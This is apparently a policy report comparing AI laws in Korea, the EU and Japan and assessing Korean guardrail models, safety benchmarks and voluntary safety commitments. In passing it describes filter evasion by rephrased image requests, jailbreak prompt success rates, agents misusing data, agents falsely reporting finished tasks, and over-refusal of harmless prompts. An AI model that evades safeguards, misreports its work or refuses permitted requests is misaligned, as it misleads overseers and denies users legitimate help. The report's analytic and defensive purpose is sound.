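The laws differ even more on AI that makes sexual images of real people. From late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that millions of sexualised images of adults and minors, mostly women and girls, followed, and that Elon Musk's companies took weeks to bring the problem under control.

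Korea's AI Basic Act took effect during that period, on 22 January 2026, but it could have done little. The Act requires a visible label on realistic images, which does not undo the harm to the woman pictured. It does not forbid offering a tool that makes such images, so MSIT would have had no breach to correct if the tool had labelled them. Korea's criminal law is much stricter, but it mainly targets the people who make, share or watch sexual deepfakes.

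Japan's Act fits the problem better in one respect, because Article 16 expressly covers cases where misuse of AI infringes people's rights. The government could investigate and advise the company to block such requests, but it could not use the Act to force the company to block them.

The European AI Act had no specific ban at the time either. The Digital Omnibus added one, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers tools made for producing non-consensual sexual images, and general tools if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards are removing certain training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, and using guardrails that check prompts. The provider must also respond when users report misuse or find a way around the safeguards.

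This makes the quality of a guardrail a legal question. Suppose an image editor blocks the word "undress" but carries out a request to "make the clothes transparent". Users can get around that filter without technical skill, so the provider would struggle to call it adequate. If the provider blocks both requests and quickly fixes new loopholes, it has a good defence even if a determined user occasionally gets past the filter.

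For adults, the ban covers only realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It generally would not cover an edit that puts a woman in a bikini without her consent, or some of the violent and humiliating scenes that users made with Grok, unless those scenes were also sexually explicit.

The European Commission, rather than a national authority, can now enforce the AI Act for a chatbot built into a very large platform such as X. In November 2026, the US states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, xAI. Harrison Dupré reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about the safety of its AI, a claim that does not depend on a special AI law.

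### Can one compliance programme serve all three?

A company can use the same core compliance programme in South Korea, the European Union and Japan, but it will need to do more than translate its European documents for Korea. Eichen warns that an existing programme may not be enough there, especially for AI-using operators, whose duties go beyond those of a European deployer. A system classed as high-risk in Europe may not be classed as high-impact in Korea, and vice versa.

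A and B could use the same core materials in all three places: a list of risks, test results, an account of the training data, logs, a method for human intervention and a record of incidents. If they prepare these to the European standard, they will have most of what Article 34 requires in Korea and much of what the Japanese guidelines recommend. They could also run the same test for bias against women in each place, using local applicants' data.

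B must handle its roles and the formalities separately in each jurisdiction. In Korea, it must publish its main measures and plan how to answer users who want an explanation. In Europe, a new system will need a conformity assessment and an entry in a public database, and B will have to prepare instructions for the employers. If B sells A's system under its own brand in Europe, it may become the provider and take on most of the duties. In Japan, B mainly needs someone who follows the guidelines and can answer the government's questions.

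B may also have no European rights assessment to reuse in Korea. European law will require one mainly from public bodies, providers of public services, and companies that assess credit or price life and health insurance, but not from an ordinary private employer.

Labels are easier to harmonise. The EU requires the provider of the generative system to add machine-readable marks, while Korea places the labelling duties on the business that delivers the service to users. A photo app that adds both a hidden mark and a visible logo to realistic pictures should satisfy most of the requirements in both places. The app would label some pictures unnecessarily, but this costs less than maintaining a separate version for each country.

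Incident reports are harder to combine. Under Korea's Guidelines, developers of high-performance AI should send a first report within 24 hours. The European code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. A developer could apply the 24-hour deadline worldwide, but it would then send European officials many early reports with almost no facts. A single investigation team with a separate reporting schedule for each regulator makes more sense.

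According to 심, Amazon Web Services argues that differences between national rules discourage investment and that regulation should build on international standards. Standards would help with shared technical work, such as testing and record-keeping, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether an employer is a user or a deployer, because that is a political choice about who should be responsible.

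### A copy of European law, or a middle way?

The claim that Korea copied the EU is partly true. Both laws list sensitive fields, set rules for AI-generated content and very large models, and apply beyond their borders.

Korea left out the EU's bans, its conformity assessment and most of its duties for deployers, and added a large programme to promote the AI industry. It also gave AI-using operators a larger share of the compliance work. The two laws therefore differ in who must act and what happens if they don't.

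The description of the Act as a middle way fits sanctions better than timing or employers' responsibility. Korea's fines are small, while Europe's are large and Japan has none. But Korea was the first of the three to apply detailed duties to AI in hiring. On MSIT's reading, it also requires nothing of employers, whereas Europe will give them specific duties and Japan at least requires them to cooperate.

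The comparison may also change, because both Korea and Europe are revising their laws. 이 and 남 report that Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who heads the Korean association for AI law, expects the European rules to have little immediate effect but thinks the government may draw on their criteria when it amends the Korean provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI. The pending bill to divide labelling duties between developers and operators resembles the European approach, and the presidential council's plan to protect affected persons would bring Korea closer to Europe by addressing the Act's biggest omission.

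Europe has relaxed some of its rules. Besides the delays, the Digital Omnibus weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. This is close to a Korean duty of effort, although Europe has kept its large fines and added new bans.

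## Which safety tools have companies in Korea built, and how well do they work?

Korean companies have built guard models that screen what people ask an AI system and what it answers. They have also built Korean test sets and procedures for reviewing new services. The best-documented guard models come from Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, and the telecoms company KT. Both score well in their makers' own tests, but Kakao's does worse when a competitor tests it. Most of these tools help with only a small part of what the AI Basic Act requires.

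### How a guardrail works

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to steal from a friend. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, first scores the request for each harm on a list, perhaps 0.93 for crime and almost zero for the rest. The guardrail blocks the request if any score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, say 0.5. Otherwise, the main model writes an answer, and the guardrail checks that too before the user sees it.

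The second check is needed because the same request can lead to a good or a bad answer. Kakao's *AI's self-protection system* gives the example of a pupil who suggests secretly photographing a test paper. The chatbot might help or talk the pupil out of it. Other requests, such as a question about disinfecting a cut with soju (a Korean spirit), are risky whatever the answer, so it can make sense to warn the user straight away.

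The simplest classifier is a rule filter, which blocks listed words or patterns. It runs quickly on little computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. It works well for text in a fixed format, such as identity numbers, but it misses slang and unusual spellings, and it blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word.

A guard model is a language model trained only to classify text. It takes context into account, so it can distinguish a malicious instruction from a request to translate one. If an operator used a large commercial model for both checks, it would have to run a large model three times per message instead of once, so Kakao trained smaller models for the job.

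Developers can also train the main model to refuse harmful requests. This needs no extra software, but a company that rents the model can't easily change what it refuses. Trained models can also still misbehave. KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) describes about 30,000 prompts, 95 per cent in Korean, that the company wrote to make models misbehave. The prompts succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time against KT's own model, Mi:dm 2.0, and 40.2 per cent of the time against the larger of two EXAONE 3.5 models from LG AI Research. Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, because few write such prompts. Still, these rates are a good reason to put a guardrail around a model that already has safety training.

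Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. In KT's tests, its Mi:dm model responded safely to 92.4 per cent of harmful prompts but wrongly refused about 13 per cent of harmless ones on sensitive topics. LG's larger EXAONE model responded safely to 88.6 per cent of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. KT calls its own result a natural trade-off, but EXAONE's results make that explanation only partly convincing.

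### One million messages a day

Like detectors of AI-made pictures, even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a public chatbot receives one million messages a day, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful. The filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

harmful messages stopped: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

harmless messages stopped: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

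The filter stops 10,940 messages, and fewer than one in eleven of them is harmful. It also lets 50 harmful messages through.

The operator can change the balance by moving the threshold. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the other rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same filter.

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless wrongly blocked | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages stopped |
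|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strict) | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| 0.8 (lenient) | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks 40 more harmful messages and 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 harmless messages for each harmful one. That might be worth it for messages that describe a method of suicide, but hardly for rude jokes. An operator can therefore do better by setting a separate threshold for each type of harm.

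Kakao made the model that looks for attacks in users' requests lenient, reasoning that blocking a normal user was worse than missing an attack, because another of its models would still check the answer. The company planned to catch more attacks in later updates. Leniency is sensible for a general chatbot, as long as the operator runs both models.

Adding layers reduces harmful answers by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because a request subtle enough to mislead the first classifier is also more likely to mislead the next one. If the layers failed independently, with the main model refusing 80 per cent of the 50 missed requests and the answer check catching 80 per cent of the rest, only two harmful answers a day would reach users.

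Companies usually report a guard model's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked messages that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 is perfect, but the score depends heavily on what share of the test messages are harmful. If half of them are, the filter at the 0.5 threshold has a precision of 99 per cent and an F1 of 0.97. On the chatbot's real traffic, the same filter has a precision of under 9 per cent and an F1 of 0.16. A high published F1 is therefore a poor guide to how many innocent users a filter will wrongly flag.

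### Kakao's Kanana Safeguard

Kakao (2025) released three guard models on 27 May 2025 and described itself as the first Korean company to publish such models openly. All three are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

- **Kanana Safeguard** checks requests and answers for seven harms: hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and misinformation.
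- **Kanana Safeguard-Siren** checks requests for four legal risks: content unsuitable for minors, requests for professional advice, personal information and intellectual property.
- **Kanana Safeguard-Prompt** looks for attempts to manipulate the chatbot or extract its hidden instructions.

Kakao split the work among three models because the tasks need different information and amounts of computing. The first two models have 8 billion parameters each, while the third is much smaller. Each returns its result as a single code, which is faster than writing a sentence.

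According to Mozilla.ai's *kanana safeguard* page, the main model returns a verdict without a probability score, so operators have no threshold to adjust. An engineer who runs the open model directly could read the underlying probabilities, but a small company that installs it as a package probably would not.

On Kakao's internal Korean test, the main model reached an F1 of 0.946, ahead of models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary by Featherless, a company that hosts models. Featherless' *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* gives an F1 of 0.926 for the legal-risk model. Kakao sorted its test items by difficulty, from cases a model must get right to long or error-filled messages, which makes the results more informative than those from a test with only easy questions.

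The main model judges a request together with its answer but does not follow a conversation over several turns. Featherless also mentions false alarms in some specialist fields. Kakao warns that a "safe" verdict means only that the text fits none of the listed harms. For example, a chatbot answer that gives a customer the wrong refund deadline would probably pass.

Kakao's May 2025 Kanana Safeguard models still appear to be current. Kakao presented them to a government and industry council on 27 August 2026, and 박수형's report of the meeting mentions no successor.

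### KT's SafetyGuard

KT's guardrail also has an input check and an output check. The output check covers 11 categories. Some, such as hate and self-harm, overlap with Kakao's, but others do not, including political and religious neutrality, weapons, and claims by the AI to have feelings. KT has openly released one part, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe.

To build it, KT's engineers took Meta's English-oriented guard model, subtracted the parameters of the ordinary Meta model it came from, and added the difference to a Korean language model. The difference represents roughly what Meta's model learned about judging harm, so KT did not have to teach all of that from scratch. The engineers then trained the combined model on Korean examples, including slang and euphemisms.

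KT also designed its guard model for chatbots that display an answer while still writing it. A guard that waits for the whole answer acts too late, because the user has already read most of it. KT cut its training texts into progressively longer pieces of 100, 200, 300 characters and so on, to teach the model to judge unfinished answers. On KT's test of 7,342 items, half of them harmful, the model scored 0.984 on both whole answers and pieces. Kakao's model fell from 0.935 to 0.904 when it saw only pieces.

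A second KT model rates the severity of violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate from 0 to 3. This gives operators more control than a single verdict does. For example, they can block even level 1 in an app for children but only level 3 in a tool for crime novelists. KT acknowledges that its tools mostly handle text and do not yet cover the specific risks of fields such as law and finance.

### Every maker wins its own test

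The most useful comparison of guard models in Korean, from 2026, also comes from a competitor. The Korean firm Marker published its guard model, K-SafeGuard, on 3 July under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Featherless' *MarkrAI/ksafeguard-8b* (2026). K-SafeGuard judges whether a request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether the answer is harmful. The model's own page, MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b*, compares it with five others. Marker built K-SafeGuard on a language model that Kakao had released openly, which helped Marker outperform Kakao.

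Kakao's main guard model has now been through several tests:

| Test | Who ran it | Kanana Safeguard (F1) | Tester's own model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakao's internal test | Kakao | 0.946 | Same model |
| KT's internal test | KT | 0.935 | 0.984 |
| Public Korean ethics questions | KT | 0.802 | 0.978 |
| Harmful and harmless requests, translated | Marker | 0.804 | 0.954 |
| Attempts to get round safeguards, translated | Marker | 0.766 | 0.983 |
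| Harmless Korean requests that sound harmful | Marker | 0.745 | 0.917 |

A company trains its model on its own definition of harm and usually writes its test to the same definition, so its model can outscore others without any cheating. If KT counts an AI's claim to have feelings as harmful, a model that Kakao never trained to look for such claims will lose marks on KT's test. K-SafeGuard may also have had an advantage because it follows the format of WildGuard, an American guard model whose test set Marker translated for the comparison.

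Korean-made models are not always clearly better at handling Korean than foreign ones. On the last test in the table, Kakao's model scored 0.745 and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.742, which is practically a tie. Some foreign models are also weak comparisons, so outscoring them in Korean is only a modest achievement. Google's ShieldGemma is available in English, and NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) covers nine languages but not Korean.

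An independent body could settle much of this by running every model on a test that none of the makers had seen, but no such comparison of Korean guard models appears to exist.

### Why translated tests are not enough

Some everyday Korean phrases sound dangerous when taken literally. "Drug gimbap" is a rice roll so tasty that people can't stop eating it, and a "murder smile" is a charming one. MarkrAI says guard models block such phrases because they were trained on translated English data. In MarkrAI's test, K-SafeGuard blocked 12.4 per cent of harmless requests, and the next-best model blocked 31.4 per cent.

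These rates apply to deliberately confusing requests, not normal traffic. If 2 per cent of the million daily messages contained such phrases, K-SafeGuard would wrongly block about 2,480 of them and its nearest rival about 6,280. The difference would matter more for a restaurant-booking chatbot, where people often ask for drug gimbap.

Translation also causes problems earlier, when companies collect training data. Kakao found many hostile prompts in English and Chinese but few in Korean. When it asked a language model to translate them, the prompts disrupted the model's translation. Conventional translation software avoided that problem but sometimes changed the meaning so much that a prompt was no longer an attack. Kakao had to retranslate those prompts or discard them.

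Some harms hardly exist outside Korea. Many tenants there pay *jeonse*, a very large deposit, instead of monthly rent, and swindlers try to steal it. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests for different countries, gives *jeonse* fraud as an example of a local risk that a common international test would miss. The benchmark has 450 prompts per country, and half of its detailed categories are specific to that country.

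AI agents can also behave differently in Korean than in English. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives the Korean results from the joint exercise by national safety institutes. One agent passed 59.5 per cent of the safety tests in English but 39.5 per cent in Korean. A second passed 24.0 per cent in English and 20.4 per cent in Korean. The agents stopped to ask for clarification more often in English and tended to go ahead with the task in Korean.

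Companies that adapt a model can make it less safe in Korean without noticing. In experiments for *Lost in Refusal* (2026), researchers trained a model further on 600 harmless examples in English, Korean or Chinese. Whichever language they used, the share of Korean answers that a guard model flagged as unsafe rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the guard model is less reliable in Korean. Its agreement with 120 labelled examples was 0.87 in English and 0.60 in Korean. A company that adapts a model should therefore have Korean speakers read a sample of its Korean answers.

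### AssurAI and other Korean test sets

The broadest Korean test set is *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025). A team from the university KAIST, the standards body TTA, Kakao, the data company Selectstar and two other universities built it. It has 11,480 items: 9,560 for text, 1,160 for images, 430 for video and 330 for audio. They cover 35 risks, from hate speech and fraud to people relying on AI too much.

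Experts wrote the first 10 per cent of the items as examples for Selectstar's crowd workers, who produced the rest. Three people labelled each item independently. Other experts then looked for errors and bias, and Kakao tried the set on commercial models. The process is careful, but people can still reasonably disagree about what is harmful.

Lim and colleagues tested four open models on the text items, and another AI model rated the answers from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). The average scores were 3.90 for LG's EXAONE 3.5, 3.87 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 3.79 for Mistral and 3.30 for Meta's Llama 3.1. The differences among the first three were not statistically significant.

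An average score doesn't show how often a model gives a dangerous answer, which is what an operator most needs to know. A model that scored 4 on nearly all of 40 questions would average about 3.9. A model that scored 5 on 29 questions and 1 on the other 11 would have about the same average, but few people would want to release it to the public.

The gaps may be larger for video. Google's Veo 2.0 averaged 4.06 on simple requests but 1.88 on requests that asked it to work through a problem step by step. However, the second average covers only 17 videos, and the AI judge saw a single frame from each. The set is also fixed, so developers who know it can train for it. Kakao now uses the set alongside its own questions about Korean services.

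Tests that combine text and images are newer. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which KT and the government helped fund, covers Korean cultural risks in these combined inputs. It found that guard models still miss a noticeable share of unsafe inputs. ETRI, a state research institute, has published Safe LLaVA, a safety-trained image model, and an accompanying test set.

### Review procedures and products for business

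The internet company Naver has worked on procedures as well as software. In July 2026 it published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Framework, which sorts the risks of AI services into 110 items and covers each service from planning until after launch, according to 유선희 of the news site Newsway. The previous version mostly covered models. Covering services is useful because the same model can be safe in a search box and risky in an app for teenagers.

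Kakao's safety team reviews planned services and sends comments to the department responsible. A service can launch once the team considers the remaining risk acceptable and a company-wide risk group approves. 박서린 of ZDNet Korea reports that Kakao cannot put every service through this process, so it also gives developers checklists and guidelines.

Kakao used to have people score each of its models' answers, and has since built a platform to do more of this work. In August 2026 it announced that two of its small Kanana-2 models had scored 0.70 on a combined measure of harmfulness and bias, ahead of similar models from Google and Alibaba, according to Kim (2026) in *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment*. Kakao ran this test on its own platform, as 변 (2026) points out in *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다*.

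Smaller firms sell guardrails to companies that do not want to build their own. 김동원 of ZDNet Korea reports that ITCEN CLOIT presented a product in October 2026 that checks questions and answers without requiring changes to a company's existing chatbots and agents. The product is for in-house systems, which mostly fall outside the AI Basic Act, so its customers are probably more concerned about data leaks than about MSIT enforcement. *TUNiB Builds Safeguards for Generative AI and AI Agents* (Kwon, 2026) describes another specialist. The card company BC Card has published *MoAI-Privacy-Filter*, which finds personal data in Korean and English text so that software can mask it.

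### Agents are harder to guard

An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text, and each action may look harmless on its own. For example, an agent could open a customer list, copy it and attach it to an email, perhaps without writing anything that a hate-speech filter would flag.

Tests suggest that current guard models often miss unsafe instructions given to AI agents. *SafePro* (2026) tested two leading guard models, from OpenAI and Alibaba, on unsafe instructions of the kind a professional might give an agent. OpenAI's model detected 50.5 per cent of them and Alibaba's detected 10.9 per cent. The test was not specific to Korea, but Korean guard models use similar methods, and their makers have mostly tested them on conversation.

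Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, told a developers' conference in October 2026 that an agent needs a check at each step to see whether it has exceeded the authority the user gave it. Kakao wanted to add such checks as soon as possible but did not yet have them in its services. These checks do not always need a guard model, since ordinary software can enforce a spending limit, for example.

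### Which duties can a tool help with?

Guardrails do little to help companies meet the notice and labelling duties, which are the main duties for most chatbot companies. Kakao meets part of the labelling duty with an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, which it added to AI videos in September 2026.

Safety tools are more relevant to high-impact and high-performance AI:

| Tool | Duty it helps with | What people still have to do |
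|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | User protection (Article 34); reducing the risks of high-performance AI (Article 32) | Choose the harms and thresholds; deal with complaints |
| Personal-data filter | User protection (Article 34) | Make sure the company may use the data at all |
| Test sets and hostile prompts | Finding and assessing risks (Articles 32 and 34) | Decide which risks are acceptable, and fix the others |
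| Guardrail logs | Documentation (Article 34); monitoring incidents (Article 32) | Investigate and report |
| Watermark or label | Marking output (Article 31) | Give advance notice |

A content filter such as Kanana Safeguard can still miss the main danger. For example, a recruitment site that ranks job applicants outputs a list of names and scores. If the model unfairly scores women lower, each line would still look harmless and contain nothing for the filter to block.

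No filter can provide the explanation that Article 34 requires. A guard model can classify an answer as crime-related, but it cannot explain why a different model ranked an applicant 300th. A filter also cannot provide redress, because someone has to hear the complaint, correct the decision and perhaps pay compensation.

Human oversight also needs people with the authority to intervene, though a guardrail can flag cases for them. Their workload depends on the filter's threshold. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds per blocked message, the filter in the middle row of the earlier table creates about 91 hours of work a day, enough for eleven or twelve full-time staff. The lenient setting creates about 15 hours, which two people could handle. MarkrAI warns that its model makes mistakes and does not replace human review.

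### Did the Act prompt these tools?

There is no good evidence that the Act prompted Kakao to build its guard models. Kakao released them four months after the government promulgated the Act, but more than three months before MSIT presented its first draft of the Enforcement Decree. Kakao's announcement mentions a need for technical and regulatory safeguards but doesn't name the Act. The company knew that a law was coming, but it also had ordinary commercial reasons to prevent its chatbots from producing embarrassing responses.

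The Act had a clearer influence on KT, where it helped to shape a programme that already existed. KT published its first report on responsible AI in October 2024, two months before the National Assembly passed the Act. In a March 2026 revision of its report, KT states that it analysed the Act when it designed its approach to risk.

Kakao's internal transparency guideline has the most direct link to the Act. Kakao issued it to coincide with the Act's start, and it emphasises advance notice and labelling, the two duties that apply to almost every generative AI service. This is consistent with companies responding most to rules that are clear and cover them.

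Other regulators may eventually influence guardrails more than MSIT does. The August council at which Kakao presented its models belongs to the broadcasting and communications regulator, which is considering how to protect users of AI services from illegal and harmful content. Participants discussed how to encourage companies' own safeguards and agreed that technology alone would not be enough. Lee Seong-yeop, who chaired the discussion, wants future legislation on user protection to reflect what the technology can do. Such a law could require companies to filter content in ordinary chatbots, which the AI Basic Act does not.

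## Do voluntary partnerships anticipate binding duties or replace them?

Voluntary safety work in Korea has mostly anticipated the AI Basic Act or gone beyond it. Some groups have offered voluntary measures as a substitute for a binding duty, but the government does not appear to have dropped or suspended any duty as a result.

A partnership anticipates the law if it builds something that a later duty requires. It replaces the law if a company or lobby group offers it as a reason not to impose or enforce a duty, or if the government accepts it as one. The same partnership can do both. A company that already watermarks its AI images is ready for a law on watermarks, but it might also tell lawmakers that its watermarks make such a law unnecessary. Comparing the dates and contents of the partnership and the law is enough to test for anticipation, but showing replacement requires evidence of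 what companies asked for and why officials agreed.

Some voluntary partnerships help companies meet existing duties rather than anticipate or replace them. For example, Kakao added Google DeepMind's watermark to its AI videos in September 2026, eight months after Article 31 began to require labels. The watermark could also help Kakao prepare for Ahn Cheol-soo's bill, which would require developers to embed machine-readable marks.

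### The promises made in Seoul

Companies made two sets of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when Korea's first AI bill was about to lapse. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories to the first set, including Naver and Samsung Electronics. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

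The second promise, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), was broader and less firm. Fourteen companies signed it, and Cisco joined that August. Six of the signatories are Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. The signatories committed to internal policies for finding risks and responding to safety incidents, but would consider outside evaluations only "where appropriate". They would also "work towards" labelling methods such as watermarking. The pledge has no deadline and does not require companies to report their progress.

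Both documents anticipated parts of the Act, which now requires risk assessment and incident response under Article 32 and labelling under Article 31. The promises did not prevent legislation, as the National Assembly passed the Act seven months later.

On paper, the frontier commitments are stricter than Article 32 in one respect, because the article requires developers to reduce risks but sets no level of risk at which they must withhold a model. However, the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Naver and Samsung could reasonably say that few or none of their models qualified. Similarly, no Korean model is known to have reached the Act's compute threshold.

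### What the signatories did next

More companies joined the frontier commitments later, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Twelve of them have published the kind of framework they promised. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

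*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, apparently because it includes IBM and Samsung. Naver delivered the document it had promised, but Samsung's was narrower. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported soon after the deadline that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of the commitment.

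A company can publish a framework without committing itself to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and Naver came second to last with 10 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that companies could already have written much better ones.

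The scores measure what the documents contain, not how safely the companies behave. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and applying them takes judgment. SaferAI, which did the scoring, also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the companies are careless, but better evidence that outsiders can hold the companies to few commitments, because many frameworks describe important steps, such as pausing development, as things the company "may consider".

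### Naver rewrites its framework

Naver left out some of its original promises when it brought its framework closer to the Act. In its first framework, NAVER (2024) aimed to test its most advanced AI for signs of a loss of human control every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. It also barred the deployment of systems in its highest risk category.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, cites the Act's entry into force as one reason for its move from models to services. Naver gave the same reason when it presented the framework at a forum in Seoul the next day, according to Lee's *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (2026).

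The Act has clearly influenced Naver's new framework, which has a "special domain" for areas where companies use high-impact AI as the Act defines it. If a service in that domain could have a large effect on people, Naver promises to assess its impact before launch and evaluate it again afterwards. This commitment is firmer than Article 35 of the Act, which only requires an effort to assess the impact.

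On realistic AI content, Naver promises less than the law requires. Naver's framework calls for clear notices when such content might mislead or harm users, but the Act requires a notice whenever people could mistake the content for reality. A Naver team that followed only the framework could therefore break the Act.

The new version omits the quarterly tests, the section on loss of control and the rule against deployment. Under the Seoul commitments, Naver may change its approach but should publicly explain why. Naver explains the move from models to services, but not what happened to the tests. It may still run them, but nobody outside the company can tell. Article 32 would require such tests only if a Naver model met the article's three criteria.

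The new framework covers more people than the Act, as MSIT interprets it, does. It aims to protect "members of society" as well as users from physical harm, economic loss and unjust discrimination. That could include a small shop that an AI shopping assistant never recommends. But the framework promises a feedback channel only to users, so the shop would have no obvious way to complain.

### Agreements with foreign developers

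Three leading foreign developers signed safety agreements with Korean authorities in 2026. Google DeepMind signed with MSIT in April, OpenAI with the Korea AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 17 June, and Anthropic with MSIT the next day.

OpenAI and AISI agreed to share methods and benchmarks for testing AI in high-risk fields, and to exchange technical information for tests that suit the Korean language and society. 김미정 of ZDNet Korea reports that they had not yet settled the specific tasks and timetable when they signed. The agreement with Anthropic covers the risk of misuse in Korean, red-team tests of AI agents, and cybersecurity. 김미정 adds that the two sides plan to look for AI-related vulnerabilities in finance and other sectors, and to share information about threats quickly.

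Agreements like these can deal with new risks sooner than a law can. Kim Hyun's bill on AI agents reached the National Assembly a week after Anthropic agreed to help test such agents, and it was still far from a vote in August. The agreements also put Korean evaluators in contact with people who know the models well, which a ministry cannot easily do by issuing an order.

The OpenAI agreement could also help with a duty that MSIT has barely begun to apply. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, expects cooperation on the threshold of 10^26 operations, because the authorities need developers' help to check how much computing went into a model. If OpenAI supplied those figures, the agreement would clearly anticipate a binding duty. MSIT can already demand data when it suspects a breach, but its fines are too small to matter much to OpenAI.

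News reports of the Korean agreements do not mention access to unreleased models or computing records. In the United States, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI safety institute test their models directly, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Without similar access, Korea's AISI can test the public version of a model but not one the company is about to release.

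Korean evaluators' access to AI models also depends on the US government. Six days before Anthropic's agreement with MSIT, the US issued an order against foreign access to the company's two most capable models. An agreement with MSIT therefore cannot guarantee that Korean evaluators will be able to use the models they most need to test.

### Who sees the test results?

AISI tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but published only a list of the models and what it had tested. The main exception was Kakao's Kanana, which it evaluated with the standards body TTA. 이나연 of ZDNet Korea reports that the institute published its first detailed report on 15 June. It covers a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Agents that were good at their tasks did not always handle data safely, and some reported that they had finished a task when they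 had not run the necessary tools. The report identifies the models only by letter.

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, now plans to publish as much as possible unless the company refuses, and may hide a model's name if asked. This is a reasonable way to keep companies willing to take part. But a company has most reason to refuse when its model does badly, so the published results may look better than the full set. Developers can learn what to fix from anonymous results, but a hospital can't use them to choose between two products.

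According to 이나연, some in the industry suspect a different reason for the earlier secrecy. They think the institute was reluctant to show how Korean models, including models from an MSIT-led development project, compare with foreign ones. If they are right, the ministry's interest in promoting Korean AI has limited what the public learns about its safety.

AISI also has a consortium of Korean companies, universities and research bodies. Joining such a group is weak evidence that a company does safety work. Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies in their study credit for joining the American equivalent, but did not assume that the members used it to share information about risks.

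### Voluntary measures inside the Act

The Act itself encourages voluntary action in Articles 27 to 30, which ITIF calls "soft law":

- Article 27 allows the government to publish principles of AI ethics.
- Article 28 allows companies and research bodies to set up their own ethics committees, which must include someone from outside the organisation.
- Article 30 provides for state support for voluntary testing and certification. Companies must make an effort to have high-impact AI tested or certified in advance, and state bodies must give priority consideration to products that have passed.

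These measures supplement the binding duties. An ethics committee at company B, which runs the recruitment site, might notice that the ranking treats career breaks unfairly. But even if the committee approved the ranking, B would still need a risk management plan and someone with the authority to switch the system off.

TTA has offered a voluntary certificate of AI trustworthiness since late 2023, about a year before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Article 30 of the Act gave the state a legal basis for supporting such schemes, so in this case the law built on existing voluntary work.

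A certificate does not appear to give a company any formal legal protection. The Enforcement Decree accepts equivalent measures that a company has taken under certain other laws, but a voluntary certificate is not one of them. If MSIT investigated B, a certificate would be useful evidence that B had tested its system, but much weaker evidence of whether B answers complaints or has retrained the model since the assessment. A court would probably treat it the same way, as one sign that B had taken reasonable care.

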